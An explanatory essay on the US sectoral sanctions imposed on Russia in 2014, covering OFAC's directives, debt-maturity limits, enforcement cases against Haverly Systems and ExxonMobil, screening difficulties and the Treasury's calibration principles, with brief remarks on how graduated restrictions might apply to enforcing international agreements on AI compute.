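# The 2014 sectoral sanctions on Russia and graduated responses to violations of AI agreements

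## Russia, Ukraine and American financial sanctions in early 2014

In July 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea and sent weapons to separatists in eastern Ukraine, the United States introduced financial restrictions known as the sectoral sanctions. The European Union introduced similar ones two weeks later. The American sanctions barred American investors from making new long-term loans to a handful of named Russian banks and energy companies, and from buying new shares in the banks. The companies kept their property, and Americans could still trade with them and handle their payments. Harrell (2015), in *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions*, a policy brief for the Center for a New American Security, counts this as a first, because the United States had until then used its modern financial sanctions only to freeze a target's assets outright or to shut foreign banks out of accounts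 at American ones.

### How American financial sanctions work

Economic sanctions are limits on trade or finance that a government places on a foreign state, company or person, to punish conduct or to change it. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does most of the writing and enforcing of financial sanctions. It grew out of a Second World War office that tried to keep Nazi Germany from seizing the foreign assets of occupied countries. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the office took its present form in December 1950, when President Truman blocked Chinese and North Korean assets after China entered the Korean War.

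Most American financial sanctions programs rest on one statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an executive order describing the kinds of people or companies the Treasury may sanction. The Treasury then names most of the targets, sometimes the same day and sometimes months later.

These rules primarily bind "U.S. persons", which OFAC defines as all citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the country, and American companies together with their foreign branches. A bank in Moscow is not a U.S. person, but OFAC can restrict what every American bank and fund does for it. A large foreign company usually needs Americans for two things.

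American financial sanctions work partly by cutting off access to dollar payments. Banks hold accounts with each other, called correspondent accounts, so that they can pay in currencies other than their own. When a Russian refinery pays a Korean shipyard in dollars, the money normally passes between accounts at banks in the United States, and an American bank has to agree to move it. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Ukraine* (2014), an official explained that the people on that day's list could no longer make dollar transactions because they could not send any money through the United States.

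The other is capital, since big companies outside America borrow from American banks and sell bonds and shares to American funds. By 2014 Russia's largest banks and energy firms relied heavily on American and European money. Using a foreign middleman is risky, because OFAC also forbids foreigners to cause an American to break the rules. Banks in Europe and the Gulf also often refuse to deal with people on the American list, even where their own law allows it.

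Full blocking is the most severe measure OFAC can take against a single person or company. Americans must freeze any of the target's property that they hold and stop nearly all dealings with the target. Unlike confiscation, freezing leaves ownership with the target. A blocked businessman with $1 million in a New York bank still earns interest on the money, but he cannot withdraw any of it or have the bank pay it to anyone else. OFAC names fully blocked persons and companies on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which now has thousands of entries. An American bank that finds a customer's name on the list must freeze the account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The block also extends to any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if OFAC has not listed that company.

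The measures of July 2014 need four terms from ordinary corporate finance.

- **Debt** is money a company borrows and must repay. A bank that sells a $500 million bond owes the buyers $500 million plus interest.
- **Equity** is money that investors pay in return for part-ownership. Someone who buys newly issued shares in an oil company gets a claim on its profits and no promise of repayment.
- **Maturity** is the time until a debt must be repaid. A loan made on 1 March and due on 30 May has a maturity of 90 days.
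- **Rollover** means repaying an old debt by taking out a new one. When a bank's five-year bond falls due, the bank sells a fresh bond and pays off the old holders with the proceeds.

Companies routinely roll over their debt, and few large ones keep enough cash to manage without doing so. A lender that declines to renew a loan can therefore strain a healthy company without freezing or seizing any of its assets.

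### From Crimea to the first asset freezes

In late February 2014, Ukrainian President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv after months of protest. Within days Russia was sending forces into Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea where it already had a naval base under an agreement with Kyiv. Few officials in Washington had expected this. According to Harrell, American officials had little interest in anything that risked a military clash with Russia, and they saw no practical way to give Ukraine enough weapons to defeat Russian forces. Sanctions were therefore the main means of coercion left.

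On 6 March, President Obama's *Executive Order 13660* (2014) declared a national emergency, which became the basis for the later sanctions. The order let the Treasury block the assets of people who threatened Ukraine's territory or its democratic institutions, misappropriated its state assets, or claimed to govern any part of it without Kyiv's permission. Officials told reporters in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order on Ukraine* that the order did not yet name anyone, although Harrell dates the first round of sanctions on Crimean separatists to that day. The only people immediately affected were some Russians and Ukrainians who lost American visas under a separate State Department measure. The officials presented the empty list as an advantage, suggesting that people in Russia and Crimea should be wondering whether they would be added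 to it.

At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether the administration would roll back the measures if Russian troops returned to their bases. The official answered that a withdrawal would "very much affect our calculus" but did not elaborate. Russia therefore had a general assurance that its conduct would count, but no stated terms for relief.

Crimea held a referendum on joining Russia on 16 March, without Kyiv's consent. That day Obama (2014) issued *Executive Order 13661*, which let the Treasury sanction people for their positions as well as their actions. It could now block the assets of any Russian government official, any company in the Russian arms industry, and anyone who gave material support to a senior official. The order took effect just after midnight and named seven people, including Vladislav Surkov, an aide to President Vladimir Putin, and Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime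 minister. The Treasury added four more under the first order: Yanukovych, the Ukrainian politician Viktor Medvedchuk and two leaders of the Crimean separatists. More than two weeks into the crisis, the United States had sanctioned eleven people. The European Union listed 21 the same day.

Even at this stage the administration was limiting its sanctions. In its *FACT SHEET* (2014), the White House announced that it would target the personal assets of businessmen close to the Russian leadership, "but not companies that they may manage on behalf of the Russian state".

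Officials also cited market losses as a sign that their actions were working. Russian shares had fallen 14.7 percent since 20 February, and the ruble almost 3 percent. This is weak evidence, because the period begins two weeks before Obama signed any sanctions order and investors were also worried about the invasion. The figures don't show how much of the decline was due to fear of sanctions.

Putin moved to annex Crimea on 18 March. Two days later OFAC blocked sixteen more Russian officials, four businessmen and a bank. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Officials, Members Of The Russian Leadership's Inner Circle* (2014) identifies the businessmen as Gennady Timchenko, a founder of the oil trader Gunvor; the brothers Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, who had received about $7 billion in contracts for the Sochi Winter Olympics; and Yuri Kovalchuk, whom it calls the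 personal banker of senior officials, including Putin. PBS (2014) reported that Russia replied within hours by banning several American officials from entering the country.

### What full blocking did to Bank Rossiya

The bank was Bank Rossiya of St. Petersburg, whose largest shareholder was Kovalchuk. The Treasury ranked it as the seventeenth largest bank in Russia. It had assets of about $10 billion and held correspondent accounts in the United States and Europe. In the White House's *Background Briefing on Ukraine by Senior Administration Officials*, an official predicted that the bank would be "frozen out of the dollar" because American banks would have to close its accounts.

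By the day after OFAC listed Bank Rossiya, Visa and MasterCard had stopped processing payments for its clients. Eight days after the listing, according to The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Bank Rossiya Ends Foreign Currency Operations* (2014), the bank announced that it would work only in rubles. Banks that OFAC had not listed also had problems. Visa and MasterCard suspended service for SMP Bank, and Medetsky (2014), in *U.S. Sanctions Spread Through Billionaires' Business Empires*, traced the disruption at SMP and other lenders to the Rotenberg brothers' stakes in them.

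The Russian state helped Bank Rossiya just as quickly. *Putin Shows Support for Sanctioned Bank* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reports that Putin said he would open an account there the following Monday, and then asked for his salary to be paid into it. It also reports a more useful form of help, an instruction to the central bank to protect Bank Rossiya's clients and give the bank all possible assistance.

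For the administration, this was a fairly safe experiment. Cutting off a bank of that size from dollars could briefly disrupt the banks around it but would have little effect in Frankfurt or New York. Doing the same to one of Russia's largest banks would have been riskier. When the United States imposed the partial restrictions on much larger lenders in July, Visa and MasterCard continued to service cards from Gazprombank and the state development bank Vnesheconombank, according to The Moscow Times' *New U.S. Sanctions Won't Affect MasterCard, Visa's Russian Operations* (2014).

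### A power held in reserve

On 20 March, the day OFAC listed Bank Rossiya, *Executive Order 13662* (Obama, 2014) gave the Treasury a third and much larger power. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the secretary of state, first picks a sector of the Russian economy. The order gives financial services, energy, metals and mining, engineering, and defense as examples. The Treasury can then act against any person or company that operates in that sector, without having to show that they did anything in Ukraine.

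The order is written as another asset freeze, but it also allows milder sanctions. Its title begins with "Blocking Property", and its first section freezes everything the target has within American reach, "except to the extent provided by" statutes, regulations, orders, directives or licenses. This exception let OFAC issue a directive that banned a few kinds of transaction and allowed the rest, which it did in July.

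In March, though, the order was a threat. In the White House's *President Obama Speaks on Ukraine* (2014), Obama warned that sanctions on whole sectors could disrupt the world economy as well as Russia's, and said they were "not our preferred outcome." At the briefing that followed, a reporter asked why American sanctions always came after the fact, since they did not seem to have deterred anyone. An official replied that the new order was meant to be anticipatory, and that key sectors of the Russian economy could become targets if Russian forces moved into southern or eastern Ukraine.

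The power then went unused for almost four months. OFAC's *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13660, 13661 and 13662* (2014) gives 16 July as the date on which the Treasury secretary first applied it, to financial services and energy. Part of the delay was deliberate, because carrying out the threat would have left the government with less to threaten. Harrell writes that officials hoped the threat would hold Russia back, and that they also needed time to work out what the sanctions should be. On the day of signing, one official admitted that they were still looking for "ways we could actually operationalize this executive order".

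### An economy too large to freeze

They needed the time because of Russia's size. Its annual output before the sanctions was about $2.1 trillion, which by Harrell's count was twice the combined output of all the other countries under significant American sanctions. OFAC had never used the methods it developed against Iran and Syria on an economy that was so large or did so much business with America's allies.

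Europe had by far the most at stake. Trade between Russia and the European Union was about €369 billion a year, and European companies had invested nearly €190 billion in Russia. American trade in goods with Russia was only $40 billion. Europe therefore had most of the leverage but would also bear most of the cost of using it. Russia supplied about a third of Europe's natural gas and exported 7.2 million barrels of oil a day, so a freeze that kept a major Russian producer from selling its oil could have raised prices for every importer. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, held more assets than Bank of New York Mellon. The crash of 2008 and the eurozone crisis of 2011–2012 were recent, and officials in Washington did not want to risk a bank of that size suddenly being unable to pay its foreign partners.

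An official at the 20 March briefing described the task as designing sanctions that would hurt their targets "with the smallest possible impact on us and our allies". A colleague added that the sanctions also had to spare Ukraine's economy. Fully blocking the big companies did not meet those requirements, and sanctioning more of Putin's friends would have had little effect on a $2.1 trillion economy. In July the administration settled on partial sanctions that cut off new long-term financing and little else. Officials planned to tighten them in steps if Russia went further and lift them if it pulled back.

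Whether pressure of that sort works is still disputed, and the answer matters for enforcing agreements on AI. Suppose several governments agreed to limit the number of advanced AI chips each could hold, or the amount of computing anyone could use to train an AI model. Sooner or later a member might break one term while keeping the others, for example by training a single model somewhat above the limit. Treating that as the end of the agreement would throw away the remaining compliance, and ignoring it would invite another breach. The other members might instead respond with restrictions like those of 2014, if they could make them strong enough to matter and limited enough to reverse.

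## Restrictions short of an asset freeze

On 16 July 2014 the U.S. Treasury fully blocked eight Russian arms makers, including the rifle manufacturer Kalashnikov. It banned only some kinds of new financing for the banks Gazprombank and Vnesheconombank (VEB) and the energy companies Rosneft and Novatek. In practice, this closed the "medium- and long-term U.S. dollar lending window" to the two banks, according to the Treasury's *Announcement of Treasury Sanctions on Entities Within the Financial Services and Energy* (2014).

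The measure against the banks and energy companies was a non-blocking restriction, which bans certain dealings with a named company but does not freeze its property and allows all other business with it. Full blocking would have forbidden nearly all dealings, whereas under this measure Americans could do anything with Gazprombank that OFAC had not prohibited. OFAC's *Directive 1 (as Amended) Under Executive Order 13662* (2014), which governed dealings with the banks from that September, expressly permits "all other activities" with them unless another sanctions rule forbids it.

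Banks also handle forbidden payments differently under the two kinds of sanctions. An American bank must hold a payment involving a blocked company in a frozen account. If a payment only breaks a partial restriction, the bank returns it to the sender and reports the rejection within ten business days, as OFAC's *What do the prohibitions in Directives 1 and 2 mean* explains. The rules for goods differed in a similar way. An American who had fully paid for a Kalashnikov rifle before the company was listed could keep or resell it, but the block covered rifles a dealer held on consignment, because Kalashnikov still had an interest in them. Rosneft was under only partial restrictions, so an American refiner could buy its oil and use or resell it freely.

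Export bans and embargoes are easy to confuse with financing restrictions. An export ban stops specified goods or technology from reaching a country or user, but does not limit loans. An embargo cuts off nearly all trade with a country. The July rules restricted financing, so an American manufacturer could still sell machinery to Rosneft if Rosneft paid on time.

### The four directives

OFAC set out the restrictions in four directives. It issued Directives 1 and 2 on 16 July and Directives 3 and 4 on 12 September, and listed the companies they covered on a new register, the Sectoral Sanctions Identifications (SSI) List. The names and dates below come from OFAC's notice in the Federal Register.

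| Directive | Companies, with the date OFAC listed them in 2014 | What Americans could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (banks) | Gazprombank, VEB (16 July); VTB, Bank of Moscow, Russian Agricultural Bank (29 July); Sberbank (12 September) | Deal in new debt above a set maturity, or in new shares |
| 2 (energy companies) | Rosneft, Novatek (16 July); Gazprom Neft, Transneft (12 September) | Deal in new debt above a set maturity |
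| 3 (defense) | Rostec (12 September) | Deal in new debt above a set maturity |
| 4 (oil projects) | Rosneft, Gazprom, Gazprom Neft, Lukoil, Surgutneftegas (12 September) | Supply goods, technology or non-financial services for certain oil projects |

Despite the name, the sectoral sanctions bound only dealings with these companies and their subsidiaries. Gazprom, Lukoil and Surgutneftegas appeared only under Directive 4, so an American bank could still have lent to any of them for ten years. (OFAC has since gone much further against two of the oil companies: it fully blocked Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. and Allies Tighten Russia Energy Sanctions* (2025) reports.)

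As with full blocking, each directive also covered unlisted companies in which the firms subject to it together owned half or more. Sanctions on a subsidiary did not extend to its owner, so Rostec, a state holding company, faced only a limit on its borrowing although OFAC had fully blocked its subsidiary Kalashnikov.

The first three directives banned Americans from all "dealing" in the forbidden debt, which included making loans, buying the debt second-hand and providing services in support of it. An American fund could not buy a new ten-year VTB bond from a Swiss bank that already owned it, and an American law firm could not help VTB issue the bond. The ban on new shares applied only under Directive 1, which covered Sberbank but not Rosneft, so Rosneft could still sell new shares to Americans.

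Most other business remained lawful. OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, a collection of answers to companies' questions, confirms that Americans could still trade bonds and shares that the companies had issued before being listed. They could also make short-term loans to these companies, buy another company's bonds from a listed bank, or work with that bank when it sold new shares on someone else's behalf.

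Dollar clearing was probably the most valuable of these freedoms. American banks could still keep correspondent accounts for VTB or Sberbank and move dollars for them, a service Bank Rossiya had lost in March. A Sberbank customer could therefore still pay a Korean supplier in dollars, even though Sberbank could no longer sell a five-year bond in New York.

The maturity limits varied with the date on which the company took on the debt:

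| Date of the new debt | Directive 1 | Directive 2 | Directive 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July to 11 September 2014 | 90 days | 90 days | not yet issued |
| 12 September 2014 to 27 November 2017 | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| From 28 November 2017 | 14 days | 60 days | 30 days |

OFAC chose the 2014 limits itself. Congress required the shorter limits of 2017 in the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA).

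### What counted as new debt

Debt was "new" if the company took it on after OFAC had made the company subject to the directive. When OFAC later shortened a limit, the shorter limit applied only to debt issued from that date on. For example, an American fund that bought a 60-day note from VTB on 1 September 2014, when the limit was 90 days, could keep the note after the limit fell to 30 days on 12 September. It could not buy a 60-day note that VTB issued in October.

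This protection lasted only while the terms stayed the same. A rollover counted as new debt, so a bank whose five-year bond fell due in 2015 could not sell American buyers another five-year bond to replace it. It had to repay the old one from its own cash, find lenders elsewhere or borrow for no more than 30 days at a time. The directives pressured companies gradually, as their old debts matured.

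Loans that a company had arranged but not yet drawn were a large exception. Many companies have a credit facility, an agreement that lets them borrow up to a set amount as needed. Each withdrawal is called a drawdown. Suppose an American bank had agreed in 2013 to let Rosneft borrow up to $500 million, with five years to repay each drawdown. Rosneft could still draw on that facility in 2015, because they had fixed the repayment period, the interest rate and the maximum amount before the sanctions. If they renegotiated those terms, any later drawdown had to fit within the 90-day limit. American lenders could also leave such a facility or transfer their share to someone else.

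OFAC also allowed repeated short loans, provided the borrower repaid each one in full before taking the next and the contract did not oblige the lender to keep renewing beyond the maturity limit. An American bank could have financed Rosneft for a year with consecutive 90-day loans, but it could not have promised to do so in advance. Rosneft would have had to repay in full every three months without knowing whether the bank would lend again. Such loans are a poor substitute for a ten-year bond for a company building a pipeline or an oil field, even if the amount borrowed is the same.

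In trade finance, the restrictions depended on the listed company's role. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller once the seller proves it has shipped the goods. If the listed company was the seller, the letter could have a term of any length, because the company was not borrowing. If the listed company was the buyer, a new letter with a term above the limit was illegal, because OFAC regarded it as credit to that company. If a listed bank had issued the letter, the bank had to reimburse any American bank involved, and do so within the limit. Americans could also lend for years to, for example, an Indian refinery that wanted to buy Rosneft's oil, as long as Rosneft was not indirectly the borrower.

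### When a late payment became a loan

Companies that did not intend to lend to Russia could still break these rules by giving a buyer time to pay, which OFAC treated as credit whether or not the seller charged interest. The payment period began when ownership passed to the buyer for goods, and with the final invoice for services.

Suppose an Ohio company sells pumps worth $400,000 to a Russian energy company subject to Directive 2, and ownership passes on 1 March 2016. The invoice is due in 60 days, on 30 April, which is within the 90-day limit. The customer queries the paperwork and sends the money on 15 June, after 106 days. The seller has now given more than 90 days' credit, and accepting the money without OFAC's permission is a violation. If the bank notices, it should reject the transfer, which leaves the Russian company with both the pumps and the $400,000 until OFAC grants a license.

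OFAC advised asking for authorization before the deadline, which in this case was 30 May. Under the limit that took effect in November 2017, the deadline would have been the day the invoice fell due. A bank that bought the pumps under Directive 1 would then have had two weeks to pay.

European sellers did not have this problem under their own law. *Enforcing the Peace* (2014), a guide to the September measures by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the EU did not count payment terms as credit, so a German competitor of the Ohio company could offer the same customer six months to pay.

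Haverly Systems, a small American software company, was in almost the same position as the pump seller. On 19 August 2015 it sent Rosneft two invoices for software and support, due in between 30 and 70 days. About 70 days later, Rosneft asked for corrected tax documents before it would pay. Haverly needed several months to get them, and the 90-day limit passed in November. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for April 25, 2019* (2019) describes what followed.

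Haverly received Rosneft's payment for the first invoice on 31 May 2016, about nine months after sending the invoice. Rosneft was just as late with the second invoice, and banks rejected its payment four times between May and October. Some of the bank messages that Rosneft forwarded to Haverly mentioned a possible link to sectoral sanctions. Haverly had no sanctions compliance program and did not ask OFAC for advice. At Rosneft's suggestion, it reissued the second invoice with a new date, and the money arrived on 11 January 2017.

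Haverly agreed to pay $75,375 to settle the case, where the legal maximum penalty was $590,282. Clifford Chance's *OFAC Dings Company for Delinquent Rosneft Payments in First Enforcement Action* (2019) identifies the case as OFAC's first public enforcement of Directive 2, nearly five years after the directive took effect. OFAC criticized Haverly for ignoring repeated warning signs but accepted that the payments had done minimal harm to the aims of the sanctions. OFAC would probably have approved the payments if Haverly had asked.

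The settlement shows that the definition of debt covered transactions the directives were not meant to prevent. Rosneft gained no useful financing when a tax query delayed payment of a software bill, but its American supplier paid a penalty for collecting the money it was owed.

### An open company with a blocked president

The rules were also hard to apply when Americans could deal with a company but not with the person who ran it. OFAC fully blocked Igor Sechin, the president of Rosneft, on 28 April 2014, when Rosneft itself was under no sanctions. In May, the American oil company ExxonMobil signed eight documents with Rosneft, and Sechin signed all of them on Rosneft's behalf. Seven carried out an agreement from June 2013, and the eighth extended another existing agreement.

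OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million, the maximum for the violations. It reasoned in its *Enforcement Information for July 20, 2017* (2017) that Americans may not receive services from a blocked person, and that Sechin had provided a service by signing. It did not distinguish between his personal and professional capacities. It also cited its 2013 guidance on the Burma sanctions, in which it had warned Americans against contracts signed by a blocked minister even when his ministry was not blocked. ExxonMobil's most senior executives had known of Sechin's status, and OFAC accused the company of reckless disregard for the rules.

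ExxonMobil sued the same day. It argued that it had dealt only with Rosneft, because the contracts gave Sechin no rights or duties. It also cited the White House's March statement about sparing the companies that such men managed. On the day OFAC listed Sechin, the Treasury had made clear that Rosneft was not under sanctions. ExxonMobil added that OFAC's theory would make almost any deal with Rosneft a violation, whether or not Sechin signed it, since his work as Rosneft's president could be said to benefit every partner of the company.

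Judge Jane Boyle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas canceled the fine on 31 December 2019. Her opinion, *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), rests on the constitutional requirement that a government give fair notice of what it forbids. Boyle accepted that signing a contract could be a service. But Sechin had performed that service for Rosneft, and the regulations did not make clear whether ExxonMobil had "received" it. Official statements supported both readings. The Burma guidance did not settle the question, because under OFAC's regulations similar wording may mean different things in different programs.

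Boyle counted it against ExxonMobil that the company had never asked OFAC, and called its decision to go ahead "risky—and perhaps imprudent," but she held that the agency had the duty to be clear. She did not rule that Americans were free to sign contracts with blocked executives. OFAC had settled that question in August 2014, three months after the signings, when it published guidance that Americans may not enter into contracts signed by a blocked person, even if that person signs for a company that is not blocked.

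The guidance came just after Rosneft was added to the SSI List. An American company could still lawfully sign a contract with Rosneft, but someone other than Rosneft's president had to sign for Rosneft, and any credit in the contract could not run longer than 90 days. The rules were workable, but a company had to check the signature and the payment terms as well as the name of its partner.

### Directive 4 and the well in the Kara Sea

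Directive 4 restricted oil technology instead of finance. It barred Americans from providing goods, technology or services such as drilling and geological surveys to three kinds of project, if the project could produce oil in Russia and involved one of the five listed companies:

- deepwater projects, which OFAC defined as work at depths of more than 500 feet;
- Arctic offshore projects, meaning drilling that starts at sea north of the Arctic Circle;
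- shale projects, a category that also took in oil from limestone and several other fine-grained rocks.

Within these limits the directive was close to an export ban, and the Commerce Department added a matching license requirement for exports. The directive did not restrict other oil business. It exempted Russia's conventional fields on land, projects that could produce only gas, and wells that start on shore and run out under the Arctic seabed. Americans could transport and refine oil from a restricted project once it had left the field. They could also insure such a project or clear its payments, although the debt limits of Directive 2 still applied to Rosneft and Gazprom Neft.

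When OFAC issued the directive, ExxonMobil and Rosneft were already drilling in the Kara Sea, off Russia's Arctic coast. They had signed a $3.2 billion agreement in 2011 to develop the region. The Moscow Times' *Exxon Halts Oil Drilling in Russia's Arctic Over U.S. Sanctions* reports that ExxonMobil began moving the West Alpha rig there from Norway in July 2014. The well, Universitetskaya-1, was the most northerly in the world.

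OFAC gave American companies 14 days, until 26 September, to wind down such work. Leaving an unfinished well in Arctic waters by a fixed date was dangerous, and a week before the deadline ExxonMobil announced that the Treasury had granted it a license to stop "as safely and expeditiously as possible." The company described the extension as short and non-renewable. Russia's deputy energy minister, Kirill Molodtsov, told reporters that it ran to 10 October, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Sanctions on ExxonMobil's Arctic Oil Drilling Kicks In Oct. 10* (2014). He said the partners would drill until then.

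On 27 September, one day after the original deadline, Rosneft announced that the well was complete and had struck oil (reported the next day in The Moscow Times' *Exxon and Russia's Rosneft Find Oil at Sanctions-Struck Arctic Deposit*). The license protected the sea and the crew, but it may also have helped Rosneft confirm the oil was there. By the end of the month, ExxonMobil had abandoned nine of its ten joint projects with Rosneft, according to The Moscow Times (2014).

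The discovery did not lead to production. *ExxonMobil Exits Russian Ventures*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, quotes Samual Lussac of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, who said all Arctic offshore exploration had been on hold since 2014. He estimated that ExxonMobil had spent around $700 million on the well, and the company took a further after-tax loss of $200 million when it formally left the ventures in 2018. Directive 4 thus stopped a specific and important project while Rosneft kept producing from its older fields, but ExxonMobil also lost heavily.

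The EU also banned drilling, well testing and some other services for these kinds of oil project, but it exempted existing contracts. The United States gave its companies two weeks to exit, with extra time by special license, so the same policy had quite different effects on two oil firms with similar contracts.

### A list that software could not apply

These restrictions were narrower than a freeze, which made them less disruptive but harder to comply with. Banks process too many payments to read each one, so they rely on screening software. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), issued by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen large international banks, describes screening as comparing one string of text with another. This works reasonably well for fully blocked companies, because a matching name is enough to flag a possible violation. The group warns that for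 some sectoral sanctions, screening for names will not reveal a violation without further information about the business behind the payment.

Suppose a New York bank receives two payments from VTB on the same morning in 2015. One repays a 20-day loan made that year, and the other a 40-day loan. The bank's software finds the same name on both payments, but only the first loan was legal. Someone has to find the loan agreements and check the dates. For a sale of goods, they may need to know when ownership changed hands.

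A bank may not learn much from the payment message. Banks send most international instructions through a network called SWIFT, and ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that these messages contain limited information, so a bank may have to contact others in the chain to learn where a transfer came from. Restrictions on goods raise a similar problem. *Decoding Sanctions*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, points out that these restrictions usually identify goods by customs codes, which banks do not use in financial transactions. A payment for drill pipe does not normally show whether the pipe is going to an exempt field in Siberia or a forbidden well in the Arctic.

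The Haverly case shows that banks could catch violations but were easy to mislead. Four times, banks worked out that Rosneft's payment was for a debt older than 90 days. But their check depended on a document written by the two companies they were checking, and the payment went through after Haverly changed the date on the invoice.

Partial restrictions on an AI developer could have the same weakness. If a cloud provider were allowed to rent computing power to a listed developer for ordinary use but not for training a model above a certain size, it would need to know what the developer was doing with the chips as well as who held the account.

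Even simple name screening can go wrong. ABA Banking Journal describes a 2022 case in which MidFirst Bank processed payments for two newly blocked people because it had misunderstood how often its software supplier checked existing customers against new names on the list. The SSI List added a second task, because a bank that found a correct match still had to investigate further.

Estimates of compliance costs cover sanctions in general, so they give only a rough idea of what the SSI List added. *Mapping the implementation of compliance, a financial industry quagmire* (2026) values the market for compliance services at several tens of billions of dollars a year. It traces much of the market's growth to the penalty the United States imposed on the French bank BNP Paribas in 2014 for breaking other sanctions. Law firms, auditors and software companies compete for the work.

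In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Sue Eckert, a former American official, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that firms spend "millions and millions of dollars" to comply with sanctions. She thought regulators should explain their rules clearly enough that nobody had to pay for advice on obeying them. But in her experience, the American government had become less able to answer companies' questions as the sanctions grew more complicated.

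## Fitting the measures to Russia's foreign debt

The rules were intricate because the officials who wrote them wanted to hurt the target by an intended amount and hurt others little. Sanctions officials use the term "calibration" for setting a measure's scope and strength to achieve this.

To calibrate a sanction, a government has to estimate what the target will lose and who else will lose with it. The result can still be severe. Directive 4 stopped the Kara Sea project outright, but it left alone Rosneft's older fields and the countries that bought their oil. Mild sanctions may need no calibration. Cancelling a few visas in March 2014, for example, did not require studying the Russian economy.

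### Five principles

Daleep Singh was one of the Treasury officials who designed the sanctions. Singh (2018), in *Statement by Daleep Singh*, told the Senate Banking Committee that his team had begun by writing down five principles. Sanctions on an economy as large and connected as Russia's should be:

- powerful enough to show American resolve and the ability to impose overwhelming costs;
- responsible, so that trouble did not spread through the American and world financial systems;
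- targeted, so that they did not seem to punish ordinary Russians and strengthen Putin's story at home;
- calibrated, so that European and other allies were more likely to join;
- staged, so that officials could raise or lower the pressure and learn from each step.

Singh used "calibrated" narrowly, to describe measures that allies could accept. His first three principles also concern calibration in the broader sense, because they govern how much harm the sanctions should do and who should bear it.

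The principles conflict, because sanctions strong enough to alarm the Russian government could also alarm investors. Singh compared Russia's largest banks in size and complexity to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in 2008. The Treasury wanted bargaining power, and Singh said the objective was not to maximize the cost to Russia to the point of a financial crisis.

Singh was describing his own work four years later, and the process was probably messier than he made it sound. In March 2014, an official had admitted that the government was still looking for ways to use its new powers. But reporting from the time supports his main point. Talley wrote in *In next Russia sanctions, West plans to use scalpel, not hammer* that officials planned to target a limited number of companies and people in energy, finance and arms, and to leave the rest of those industries alone.

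### What Russia could not replace

To satisfy all five principles, officials looked for asymmetries, where Russia depended on the West much more than the West depended on Russia. Natural gas was a poor candidate because Europe needed the gas as well as Russia needing the income. Long-term capital was a better one. An American pension fund that could not buy a new VTB bond could buy another bank's bond the same day, while VTB had few other places to raise that kind of money. According to Singh, American and European firms were the dominant suppliers of capital to Russia, which could not easily replace them. He put advanced oil technology in the same category.

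Russian companies relied on foreign lenders, but this was easy to overlook because the Russian government itself had modest debts and large reserves. Harrell gives much of the credit for spotting it to economists in the Treasury's Office of International Affairs, who had studied Russia's financial system in detail. He thinks the US government would probably have missed foreign debt as a pressure point without such specialists.

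### From a ban on loans to a shortage of cash

Russia's foreign debt peaked at $732.8 billion on 1 July 2014, two weeks before the first directives, according to Interfax's *Russia's external debt down 12.4% in 2018 to $453.7 bln* (2019). Central bank figures in Reuters' *Russia's foreign debt falls by $130bn in '14* (2015) show that banks and companies owed $659.4 billion of it.

Most of this debt was not due soon. Bruegel's *Whose is Russia's external debt?* (2014) reports that in early 2014, about 23 percent had a maturity of a year or less and 54 percent had more than two years to run. But the total was so large that Russian companies would still need some $120 billion in 2015 just to roll over existing debt, according to an estimate Harrell cites.

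The sanctions barred Americans from making long-term loans to the largest borrowers, and by mid-September European lenders faced similar limits. A company whose bond fell due could cut its spending in Russia, which would weaken the economy, or ask the government for money, which would strain the state's finances. In either case it could still legally repay its Western creditors, whereas full blocking would have frozen the repayments.

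To see how the pressure builds, suppose a Russian oil producer owes foreign lenders $10 billion, with $2 billion due at the end of each of the next five years. It earns $3 billion a year after running costs and interest, and spends it all on new wells. It also has $3 billion in savings. Until the sanctions closed the bond market to it, the company sold a new $2 billion bond each year to pay off the old one, so its debt stayed at $10 billion and it did not have to cut drilling.

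| End of year | Total repaid | Savings left | Total the company has had to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| 2 | $4 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| 4 | $8 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $0 | $7 billion |

In the first year the company hardly notices. In the second it is $1 billion short, and from the third it needs another $2 billion every year. If all of that comes out of drilling, its budget for new wells falls by two-thirds. (The example ignores the interest the company saves as its debt shrinks.)

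Short loans cannot fill the $7 billion gap. The American limit for oil companies was 90 days, but the EU's was 30 from September 2014. With 30-day loans, the company would have to repay $7 billion about twelve times a year out of annual earnings of $3 billion. It would need the whole sum in hand every month, because OFAC required full repayment between loans. A 30-day loan suits a company that is waiting for a customer to pay, but it doesn't help much in repaying a five-year bond, because a month later the company will have earned only another $250 million.

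For Russia as a whole, the pressure to repay foreign debt was lower than the total owed suggests. BOFIT (2015), a Bank of Finland institute, reported that Russian banks and companies had $108 billion of principal to repay in 2015, plus $20 billion of interest. But companies owed $23 billion of that principal to their own foreign parents or subsidiaries, and many corporate groups had already postponed such payments. The remaining principal was about $85 billion, and Russian banks and companies held some $120 billion in short-term deposits abroad.

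Russia was solvent. The Gaidar Institute's *Foreign assets overtop foreign debt in all sectors* puts Russian-owned assets abroad at $1,502 billion in July 2014 and liabilities to foreigners at $1,321 billion. These totals are only partly reassuring, because the companies with the largest debts did not necessarily have the largest deposits, and a company with a bond due next month would find it hard to sell a factory in Germany in time to repay it.

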